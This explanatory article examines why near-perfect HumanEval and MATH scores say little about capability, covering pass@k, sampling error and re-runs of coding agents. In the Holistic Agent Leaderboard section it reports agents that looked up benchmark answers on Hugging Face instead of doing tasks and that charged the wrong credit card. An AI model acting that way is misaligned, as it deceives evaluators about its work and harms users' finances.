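# Benchmark saturation on HumanEval and MATH: why near-perfect pass rates from agent systems say little about underlying capability

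## What HumanEval and MATH ask, and how they are scored

HumanEval and MATH are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers have used both since 2021 to measure language models. HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming tasks. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a short final answer. When the two came out, the best models solved less than 40 percent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and less than 10 percent of MATH. By 2025, the top scores on both had passed 98 percent.

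Both single models and agent systems have scored near 100 percent. Agent systems are programs that call a language model repeatedly, run code or tests, and then submit one final answer. Such a score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, partly because of what the problems contain and what counts as solving one.

### HumanEval

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the 164 HumanEval problems to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, and a model that has seen the answers can repeat them. More than ten repositories, for instance, contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, some of which had just been included in another benchmark. Writing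 new problems reduced this risk, though Chen and colleagues conceded that it did not guarantee novelty.

Each problem has a function signature (the name and the inputs), a docstring (a description in English inside the code), a reference solution and a set of tests. The model receives the signature and the docstring and writes the rest. The first problem in OpenAI's *HumanEval* data looks like this, with the description reworded and one of its two examples left out:

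```python
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
    """Are any two of the numbers nearer together than the threshold?

    >>> has_close_elements([1.0, 2.0, 3.0], 0.5)
    False
    """
```

The other example has six numbers, among them 2.8 and 3.0, with a threshold of 0.3 and the result True. The prompt includes these input-output pairs as example tests, and an agent system can run them on a draft before it answers. The scoring tests are in a separate field of the data, and the system should never have access to them. This problem has seven scoring tests, built from four lists of numbers, and a program counts as correct only if it returns the right value on all seven. The benchmark averages 7.7 tests per problem.

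Some of HumanEval's scoring tests repeat examples from the problem's docstring. Problem 31 requires a function that decides whether a number is prime. Its docstring has seven examples, and all seven are among the thirteen scoring tests. An agent that checks its draft against that docstring has run more than half of the scoring tests before submitting.

Chen and colleagues tested the programs by running them because comparing their text with a reference solution works badly. Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common. When they scored Codex's output with BLEU, a standard measure of textual similarity, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

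Most HumanEval problems are easy. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) asked five computer science postgraduates, each with at least three years of Python experience, to rate all 164. By majority vote, they rated 84.8 percent of the problems easy, 14.6 percent medium and 0.6 percent (one problem) hard. They also labelled each problem with the one programming concept that mattered most for solving it. Five basic concepts, such as arithmetic and control flow, covered 72 percent of the set, while linked lists, trees, graphs and backtracking did not appear. The ratings are partly subjective, since all five annotators agreed on the difficulty of only 39 percent of the problems, but the set is clearly not a representative sample of programming. A perfect score would show that a system can write short, self-contained functions from a clear description.

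### Counting successes: pass@k

A language model samples its output, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore report pass@1, the share of problems solved by one sampled program, and pass@k, the share solved by at least one of k sampled programs. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five programs per problem and see whether any works, but that estimate jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

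pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n without replacement, are all wrong.

If c = 3 of n = 10 samples are correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five programs from the seven wrong ones and 252 ways to pick five from all ten, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. If fewer than k programs are wrong, every selection of k contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

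With an observed success rate of 0.3 and k = 5, a simple way to estimate pass@k is 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this method gives too low a result on average. If each program passes with probability p, then c, the number of passes in n samples, follows a binomial distribution, and the expected value of their fraction, C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), is exactly (1 − p)^k, the true chance of k failures in a row. The simple method's bias shrinks as n grows, but a little remains even when n is more than five times k, so a laboratory that drew more samples would, on average, get a better score for the same model.

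The same model scores 0.30 on pass@1 and 0.92 on pass@5. The higher score credits the model as though someone who knew the scoring tests had picked a good answer from five attempts. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one sample per problem and a little over 70 percent with a hundred.

### MATH

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, and split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus) and five difficulty levels. Early questions from the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5.

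One sample problem from MATH asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can pick if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. He can pick two yellow marbles, which is one pair, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six pairs because there are six ways to choose two colours from four, so the answer is 7.

Every MATH solution ends with its answer in a LaTeX box, and the answer checker reads only what is in the box. It compares that string with the reference answer, ignoring spaces, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepting answers with or without units and polynomial factors in any order. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that these rules cover nearly all the ways equivalent answers can differ.

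Marking only the boxed answer makes MATH easy to score, but it leaves the reasoning unscored. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard from an independent tester, includes an example in which a model lost the point through an addition error. The problem is to add three reciprocals of squared sines and cosines. The model correctly reduced the sum to 3 plus three squared cotangents and calculated those as 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but then added them to "approximately 8" instead of 9. It therefore boxed 11 instead of 12, and the checker marked it wrong. The checker would also mark a bad argument correct if it happened to reach the right number.

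Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 of the problems, with an hour to work and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. People still quote these figures as the human level on MATH, despite the small sample.

Many recent scores are for MATH-500, the 500 test problems left after *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved the other 4,500 into training data.

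### The rise in scores

The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. The highest score came from a small GPT-2 model with extra mathematical training, which beat a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Extrapolating from the trend, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent. They concluded that larger models alone would not reach that score and that progress would need new algorithms.

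OpenAI's November 2023 preview of GPT-4 scored 64.3 percent, according to *simple-evals*, a public repository where OpenAI kept its test code and a running table of results until July 2025. The table below compares some of those results with the earliest scores and one independent measurement. An asterisk marks a result on MATH-500.

| Model | HumanEval | MATH | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
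| Codex, 12 billion parameters (2021) | 28.8 | – | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (2021) | – | 6.9 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| GPT-4 preview (November 2023) | 83.7 | 64.3 | OpenAI, *simple-evals* |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 91.0 | 76.6 | OpenAI, *simple-evals* |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | 97.6 | 97.9* | OpenAI, *simple-evals* |
| o4-mini, high effort (2025) | 99.3 | 98.2* | OpenAI, *simple-evals* |
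| o3, high effort (2025) | 88.4 | 98.1* | OpenAI, *simple-evals* |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | – | 96.4* | Vals AI |

OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini without tools, so the final gains towards 100 percent did not depend on an agent system. The scores in the MATH column switch to MATH-500 halfway down because OpenAI adopted that test with its o1 model.

Vals AI later archived its leaderboard and stopped running the test on new models, citing saturation. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked in August 2026 at what the developers of four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) had published, and found no MATH-500 or HumanEval scores from any of them. They warn that a developer may drop a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so missing scores do not prove saturation.

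The survey also shows that a model can score very high on MATH-500 and still fall well behind the leading models on other tests. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has a developer-reported 98.6 percent on MATH-500, above every score in the table. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 78.7 percent, against 94.1 for the best of the four leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, it got 11.2 percent against 64.7. Those tests cover more than mathematics, so the comparison is loose, but gaps of that size could not have been predicted from the MATH-500 scores.

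### Saturation and sampling error

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer reliably tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions and also defines a numerical index of saturation. If the top models cluster at 40 percent, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again. Saturation is also different from matching human performance, since two models can both outscore every human participant and still differ measurably from each other. When the benchmark is a valid test, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task.

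How close two scores can be and still be told apart depends mostly on the number of problems. Each HumanEval problem is worth 1/164 of the total, or 0.61 percentage points, so a system that fails eight problems scores 95.1% and one that fails seven scores 95.7%.

The choice of problems also adds random error to a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar problems and estimates how much the score would vary with a different draw. For pass-or-fail marking, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of problems. A score of 95 percent on HumanEval has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 92 to 98. The same score has a standard error of 0.3 points on the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems.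 MATH-500 takes less compute to run because it has only 500 problems, but its standard error is about three times as large, at about 1.0 points.

Two models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of this noise, but not enough. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models differ by 3.1 points on HumanEval, but the paired interval runs from 7.2 points in one direction to 1.0 in the other, which includes zero. A smaller gap of 2.5 points on MATH is statistically significant. At the top of the MATH-500 leaderboard that Vals AI archived, Gemini 3 Pro has 96.4 percent, Grok 4 has 96.2 and GPT-5 has 96.0. Each model is one problem out of 500 ahead of the next, so their order is not meaningful.

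Miller's formula is also unreliable for scores near 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that at a perfect score s(1 − s) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the result appears certain. Slightly below a perfect score, the interval extends past 100 percent. For a score of 99.3 percent on 164 problems, it runs from 98.0 to 100.6. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 164 correct answers out of 164, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 97.7 percent, so a perfect HumanEval score is statistically compatible with a system that would fail about one such problem in 44.

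### A model's score and a system's score

A reported score often belongs to an agent system, and the base model, meaning the language model that the system calls, can score far lower without the surrounding program. Chen and colleagues already showed such a gap when they introduced HumanEval. They trained a second version of Codex on correct standalone functions, and it solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure rose to 44.5 percent. Choosing a sample that passed the scoring tests, where there was one, gave 77.5 percent.

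Reporting that last method's result as an ordinary score is cheating, because the method uses the scoring tests to choose the answer. Choosing with the example tests in the problem statement is legitimate but weaker. On the introductory problems of APPS, a larger set of coding problems, Codex solved 4.1 percent with one sample per problem. Chen and colleagues then drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed the three examples in the problem statement, and picked from these. This raised the success rate to 22.8 percent without further training. An agent system that does this submits one program per problem, so its developers can report the result as pass@1, the same label used for a bare model's single try.

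There are three reasons to doubt any score near the ceiling, whether a model or a system earned it. One is contamination, the presence of benchmark problems, solutions or close variants in a model's training data. HumanEval's problems were written by hand to avoid overlap with training data from GitHub, but this precaution stopped working once OpenAI released the problems there. Vals AI raises the same concern about MATH, which has been public for years.

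Grading can also introduce errors. A faulty program can pass seven tests, and a string comparison can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. Vals AI replaced the original MATH grading code with a newer program because it found the newer one much more reliable.

The last is the harness, which is everything around the model in an evaluation: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the sampling settings, and the code that extracts and grades the answer. OpenAI measured o1 at 96.4 percent on MATH-500, while Vals AI, with its own prompt and 500 problems drawn from MATH, got 90.4. That gap is more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on the Vals AI leaderboard. In OpenAI's own table, o3 scored between 87.3 and 88.4 percent on HumanEval at all three effort settings, about eleven points below o4-mini's best score, although o3 did better on graduate-level science and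 far better on factual questions. A gap of eighteen problems out of 164 is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. Perhaps o3 formatted its code in a way that the extraction step handled badly, but there is no explanation in *simple-evals*.

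## Reflexion, LATS and LDB: three coding agents run again

By early 2024, the agent systems with public code that had reported the highest HumanEval scores were Reflexion (91.0 percent), LATS (94.4 percent) and LDB (95.1 percent). All three used GPT-4 for those scores. They run the model's code against some tests and try again when a test fails, but they differ in what they do between attempts.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion, LATS and LDB alongside much simpler programs that only ask the model for another answer. The best simple program matched the best agent at well under half the cost.

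### Reflexion: written self-criticism

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write a criticism of each failed attempt and read it before the next one. On a HumanEval problem, the agent works like this:

1. The model reads the description and writes its own tests for the function. The agent throws out any that are not valid Python and keeps up to six.
2. The model writes the function, and the agent runs it on these tests.
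3. If a test fails, the model receives the code and the test results and explains in a few sentences what went wrong and what to change.
4. The model writes the function again, with the old code, the test results and the explanation in its prompt.

The loop ends when the function passes all the self-written tests or the agent runs out of attempts. The agent never sees the scoring tests, so Shinn and colleagues reported the 91.0 percent as pass@1. They reported 80.1 percent for GPT-4 alone.

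Reflexion depends heavily on the quality of the tests it writes for itself. On HumanEval, only 1.4 percent of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 16.3 percent were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1 percent, three points below GPT-4 alone. Of the HumanEval programs that failed the tests, 40 percent were correct, so the agent sent working functions back for repair. Shinn and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, because the model may identify the faulty test and leave the code alone.

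### LATS: a tree of programs

Reflexion revises one program at a time. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) keeps every program it has tried and can return to an earlier one. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2023) adapted it from Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked well in Go-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a complete program with its test results, and its children are the programs the model wrote after seeing those results.

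Every round starts by choosing a node to build on. The search begins at the root and repeatedly moves to the child s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the current estimate of how good the program and its descendants are. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, N(p) is the number of times it has visited the parent, and w is a weight, normally 1. The first term is larger for programs that have done well, and the second is larger for programs that the search has visited less often. Suppose the search has visited a parent four times. One child has a value of 0.75 after three visits, and the other has 0.50 after one. Their totals are 0.75 + 0.68 = 1.43 and 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68, so the search moves to the second child, whose lower value is outweighed by its larger second term.

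The model writes five new programs from the chosen node. LATS runs each on tests that the model wrote beforehand, four per problem when the model is GPT-4. Each program's starting value is 80 percent the model's own rating of it and 20 percent a score for how often the model produces the same answer. LATS then uses the share of tests passed as a reward and averages it into the values of the nodes above. After a failure, the model also writes a criticism that later attempts can use, as in Reflexion. The search stops when a program succeeds or after eight rounds, and LATS submits the program with the highest value.

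LATS generates up to 40 versions of one short function, in eight rounds of five, and the model also has to rate and criticise them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs more computation than Reflexion, and recommend it for difficult tasks or where performance matters more than efficiency. They first reported 94.4 percent on HumanEval with GPT-4, but the final version of their paper gives 92.7 percent.

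### LDB: values from the running program

*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) introduces LDB (Large Language Model Debugger), which gives a language model the information a programmer gets by pausing a program partway and looking at its variables. LDB starts from a draft, which can come from a bare model or another agent. It checks the draft against the example tests in the problem's docstring, so it does not depend on tests that the model made up.

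If the draft fails an example, LDB runs it on that input and divides the run into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that execute from first line to last without branching. LDB records the value of every variable after each block. The model then judges block by block whether the code does what the task requires, explains any fault, and writes a new version. LDB repeats this up to ten times. When a run is longer than ten blocks, LDB shows the model only the first five and the last five.

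One HumanEval problem requires a function `is_sorted`, which should return True if a list is in ascending order but False if the list has "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". GPT-3.5's draft returned False for any list with a repeated number, including [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4], for which the docstring gives True. Checking the draft block by block, the model marked the blocks that compare neighbouring numbers as correct and the last block, which checked whether any number appeared more than once, as incorrect. It changed "more than once" to "more than twice", and the new version passed the scoring tests.

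The variable values helped to locate the fault, but the debugging also relied heavily on the example test, which showed that there was a fault and clarified what "more than 1 duplicate" means. GPT-3.5 had the examples in its prompt when it wrote the draft, but it could not run them.

With GPT-3.5 as both writer and debugger, LDB raised the HumanEval score from 73.8 to 82.9 percent. For their headline result, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 debug programs that Reflexion's developers had published. This raised the score from 91.5 to 95.1 percent, a gain of six problems. In a later test with GPT-4o as the debugger, the score reached 98.2 percent.

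### The three agents beside simple retries

Kapoor and colleagues ran each agent on all 164 problems, five times over, and added up what the model calls cost. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from early 2024. They also ran three baselines of their own, none of which gives the model any feedback on what went wrong:

- Retry asks GPT-4 for a program up to five times and submits the first that passes the example tests. It keeps the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, at zero. GPT-4's answers vary a little even then.
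- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B. Whenever a program fails an example test, it moves on to a more expensive model: GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

In the table, the name in brackets is the model the system calls. Where two models are listed for LDB, the first wrote the drafts and the second debugged them. Costs are for one pass through the benchmark.

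| System | Reported score | Re-run: mean of five (range) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | – | 73.9 (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| GPT-4 alone | 75.0 | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Escalation | – | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | – | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | – | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0 | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9 | 80.2 (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
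| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 89.6 | 91.0 (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 95.1 | 88.9 (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | – | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8 | 80.4 (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4 | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

LDB with GPT-4 had the highest average, but it beat warming by only 0.1 points, about a sixth of one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion and LATS with GPT-4 both had lower averages than GPT-4 alone, although the ranges overlap. LATS cost about 70 times as much as GPT-4 alone, even though Kapoor and colleagues, after corresponding with its developers, had it write three programs per round instead of five.

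Reflexion's self-written tests may explain part of its poor results. GPT-4 alone submits its first program, whereas an agent that runs the same program against faulty tests may break correct code while trying to pass them.

The agents did better with the weaker model, GPT-3.5, where LATS and LDB each added more than six points to the score. Escalation scored higher than either and cost less than half as much as LDB, but it could call GPT-4 on the problems that the cheaper models failed. It is good value, but its score doesn't show whether debugging helps GPT-3.5 more than retrying does, and the re-run didn't include a plain retry with GPT-3.5 for comparison.

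HumanEval's solutions are also more likely to have been in newer models' training data, which could have favoured the simple methods. Kapoor and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the June 2023 versions of both models. GPT-4 alone scored 86.5, warming 90.6 and LDB with GPT-4 91.2. Reflexion fell to 80.2, and LATS scored 83.5 and cost $360. On one problem, LATS with GPT-3.5 was still running after five hours, and the researchers marked it as failed.

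### Why the reported scores differed

The largest fault in the LATS evaluation was that, for some problems, the developers' code ran the submitted program on only part of HumanEval's already limited scoring tests, so a wrong program could count as correct. This added about three points, nearly half of the gap between the reported 94.4 and the reproduced 88.0.

The Reflexion and LATS teams also dropped the three of the 164 problems that have no example tests, and neither team reported it. The LATS team dropped a fourth because some of its tests had caused an execution error. If the agent would have failed the dropped problems, leaving them out raises its score slightly. For example, 150 correct answers are 91.5 percent of 164 problems and 93.2 percent of 161. Zhou and colleagues later ran LATS on all 164 and found little difference. The LDB team had kept the three problems and written example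 tests for them.

LDB's gain was first measured against a low baseline. An early version of the LDB paper gave GPT-4 alone a score of 75.0 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 89.6 percent in the re-run. LDB also reached 89.6 percent when it started from GPT-4's drafts, which appears to be a gain of almost 15 points over the early baseline. The final version of the paper puts GPT-4 alone at 87.2 percent, which reduces the gain to 2.4 points, or four problems.

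The early version also said that GPT-3.5 had written the Reflexion programs behind the 95.1 score, when in fact GPT-4 had. A reader would have concluded that GPT-3.5, with good debugging, could beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. The LDB team acknowledged the error when Kapoor and colleagues pointed it out.

Chance probably played a part too. The five runs of LATS with GPT-4 ranged from 82.3 to 91.5 percent, a spread of 15 problems. Agents are expensive to run, so developers rarely run them several times or publish error bars, and a lucky run can become the official score. Reflexion's reported 91.0 is just above the best of its five new runs. LDB reached its reported 95.1 starting from one fixed set of Reflexion programs that had scored 91.5, while Reflexion averaged 87.8 in the re-run.

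Kapoor and colleagues blame the lack of a standard procedure more than the developers. HumanEval was designed for bare models, which only have to read the examples in the docstring. An agent has to run those examples, so each team wrote its own code to extract them and grade the result. Public leaderboards then listed all the scores together.

### Why trying again raises the score

A simple calculation shows how retrying can lift a score without any improvement in the model. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, regardless of how earlier attempts went. A correct program always passes the example tests, and a wrong one passes them with probability q. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

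- The program is correct and the system submits it, with probability p.
- The program is wrong but passes the examples, so the system submits it anyway, with probability (1 − p)q.
- The program is wrong and fails an example, so the system tries again, with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − q).

The system succeeds on attempt i if the i − 1 attempts before it all failed the examples and attempt i is correct. The probability of that is r^(i−1) × p. Adding this up over k attempts gives

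p + pr + pr² + … + pr^(k−1) = p(1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, r is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The pass rate is 80 percent with one attempt, 91.2 percent with two, 92.8 percent with three and 93.0 percent with five. The model is the same throughout, and the 93.0 percent result still counts as pass@1.

As k grows, the formula approaches p/(p + (1 − p)q), so for a given p the limit depends on how well the example tests catch wrong programs. Retrying achieves nothing if the tests let every wrong program through (q = 1), but if they catch every one (q = 0), even a poor model eventually approaches 100 percent. With p = 0.3, thirteen attempts are enough to reach 99 percent.

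The same reasoning explains why escalation scored below GPT-4 alone, even though it used GPT-4 as a last resort. A cheap model sometimes wrote a wrong program that passed the examples, and escalation then submitted that program without calling GPT-4.

In practice, attempts at the same problem are not independent. A model that misreads a description once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, a model always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, so its average p is 0.8 but retrying adds nothing. Real models fall between this case and full independence, so putting a benchmark-wide average into the formula overstates the gain from retrying.

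The costs in the re-run suggest the same thing. GPT-4 alone solved 89.6 percent of the problems. If attempts were independent, at most 10.4 percent of the problems would need a second attempt and about 1 percent a third, so retrying would add at most 12 percent more model calls. Retry cost 30 percent more than a single attempt. Unless the retried problems were much more expensive than average, some of them must have failed the examples repeatedly. Warming should help, since a higher temperature makes the attempts less alike. It scored 1.2 points higher than retry, but the ranges overlap.

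It is reasonable to assume that correct programs always pass the examples in a docstring, but Reflexion's 40 percent shows that they don't always pass self-written tests.

### Whether the agents help on harder problems

If blind retries keep failing on the same problems, telling the model what went wrong might help it solve them. This is the best argument for Reflexion, LATS and LDB, and it matters most on hard problems, where first attempts usually fail. HumanEval has few of those. Kapoor and colleagues consider it an open question whether reflection and debugging are useful on harder programming tasks.

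Some evidence favours the agents. Zhong and colleagues compared LDB with repeated sampling, which is much like retry, using GPT-3.5 for both. Repeated sampling stopped improving after two or three rounds, while LDB kept improving, reaching 82.9 percent after ten rounds and 84.1 percent after twenty. LDB therefore did better in the comparison missing from the re-run, though with a model that was already well behind GPT-4.

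LDB was also tested on TransCoder, a set of C++ programs to translate into Python. The gain was largest, at 9.1 points, on the problems that GPT-4 had rated hardest. But LDB could run every test in the dataset while debugging, because the original C++ program supplies the right output for any input. Few programming tasks come with such a complete check, and on HumanEval a wrong program can pass the handful of examples.

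Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tests from that of the written criticism. They ran GPT-4 in four ways on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. The model solved 60 percent alone, and the same share with self-written tests but no criticism. With criticism but no tests, it solved 52 percent, apparently because it could not tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. With both, it solved 68 percent, as one would expect if criticism helps a model use test results. However, the gain over the model alone is only four problems, less than one and a half standard errors for a score on 50 problems.

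The model also has to be good enough to criticise its own code. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model, Reflexion scored 26 percent on HumanEval, the same as the model alone.

The journal version of *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence for deliberate reasoning: OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even when both used the same amount of computation. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. More time spent reasoning can therefore improve results, but here the benefit came from training the model, while Reflexion, LATS and LDB leave the model unchanged and add a program around it.

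### Cost, held-out tasks and a shared harness

Kapoor and colleagues draw three recommendations from the re-run and from similar problems with other agent benchmarks, the main one being to report cost alongside accuracy. If a leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy alone, developers can move up by paying for more attempts, and accuracy may keep rising as they add more. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from almost zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30 percent with a million. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even researchers who care only about finding better designs should control for cost, because accuracy can rise through "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying".

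They plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other option beats on both counts. The options include mixtures of systems. For example, using warming on a random 76 percent of HumanEval problems and escalation on the rest has an expected cost of $1.93, the same as one GPT-4 run on the benchmark. The mixture's expected score is 91.2 percent, against 89.6 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone is therefore not on the frontier, and neither are Reflexion and LATS.

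Because prices change quickly, Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to publish the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), so that anyone can recalculate the cost. They consider computation a better measure than dollars for researchers comparing how models are built and trained, but a company choosing a product needs the actual price.

They also recommend keeping some tasks hidden from developers. Most agent benchmarks have at most a few hundred tasks, so a developer can build knowledge of them directly into the agent. In principle, a lookup table of answers would score 100 percent. Kapoor and colleagues found a milder case on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent, STeP, contained hand-written procedures for specific tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to open a user's profile. That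 procedure fails if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't work on other sites.

The broader the skill a benchmark claims to measure, the more its hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. New examples of the same kind are enough for one narrow task, but a benchmark for web browsing in general should have hidden tasks of kinds that developers have never seen. In the journal version, Kapoor and colleagues checked 33 agent benchmarks against this standard. Only eight had suitable hidden tasks or plans for them, and 17 had no hidden tasks and no stated plan to add any.

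The last recommendation is a shared harness that tests every agent on the same problems with the same grading code. Such tools already existed for bare models in 2024, but they did not suit agents, which may browse websites or run commands over many steps.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much the same team then built such a harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The coding tasks come from real software repositories and programming competitions, and HumanEval is not included. The evaluation took 21,730 agent runs and cost about $40,000, a little under $2 per run.

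A developer connects an agent to the harness through one small Python function. The harness can run the agent on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. It also records every model call and its cost, and grades every agent's results with the same code. Before the harness, comparable results were scarce. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for the same agent run with four or more of the models on the team's list.

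The leaderboard shows accuracy against cost, and costs differ widely. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30 percent, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Several models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and in most runs a higher setting lowered accuracy.

The team also used language models to search the logs of four benchmarks for odd behaviour that could not be seen from the scores alone. Some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and found the answer there instead of doing the task. In a flight-booking test, agents charged the wrong credit card.

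The team also found a mistake in the evaluation from the logs. A customer-service agent taken from earlier work had a data leak that invalidated its results. The shared harness had run and graded the agent without any sign of a problem, and the team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs. It then removed the agent from the analysis.

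## Coding systems with several agents: where scores above 95 percent come from

A multi-agent coding system splits programming among roles such as planner, coder, tester and debugger. The agents are usually one language model called with different instructions, so the system, like Reflexion or LDB, is a base model run in a loop. Several of these systems have scored above 95 percent on HumanEval. When the base model is strong, it accounts for most of that score, and a low baseline for the model alone can greatly exaggerate how much the system adds.

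### AgentCoder, CodeSIM and LCP

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses three agents. A programmer plans and writes the function. A test designer, which never sees the code, writes tests for ordinary cases, edge cases and large inputs. The test executor, a plain Python script, runs the code on those tests and returns any errors to the programmer. This repeats for up to five rounds.

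Tests were more often correct when a separate agent wrote them without seeing the code. With GPT-3.5, 87.8 percent of that agent's tests were correct, compared with 61.0 percent when one agent wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation.

*CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025) dropped the self-written tests. Its system, CodeSIM, has a planner, a coder and a debugger, and checks programs only against the examples in the problem's docstring. Its distinctive feature is simulation, in which the model works through an example step by step in text to check a plan or find a bug. Passing CodeSIM's finished programs to LDB raised the score further. A more recent framework, LCP, reached 96.95 percent with GPT-4, according to *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026). All of these scores are below the 98.2 percent that LDB reached with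 GPT-4o.

| System | Base model | Model alone, as published | System | Calls or attempts per problem | Tests during the run | All 164 problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder | GPT-4 | 67.6 | 96.3 | up to 5 rounds | self-written | probably |
| CodeSIM | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 95.1 | 4 calls on average, at most 45 | docstring examples | yes |
| CodeSIM, then LDB | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 97.6 | as above, plus LDB's rounds | docstring examples | yes |
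| LCP | GPT-4 | – | 96.95 | – | – | yes |

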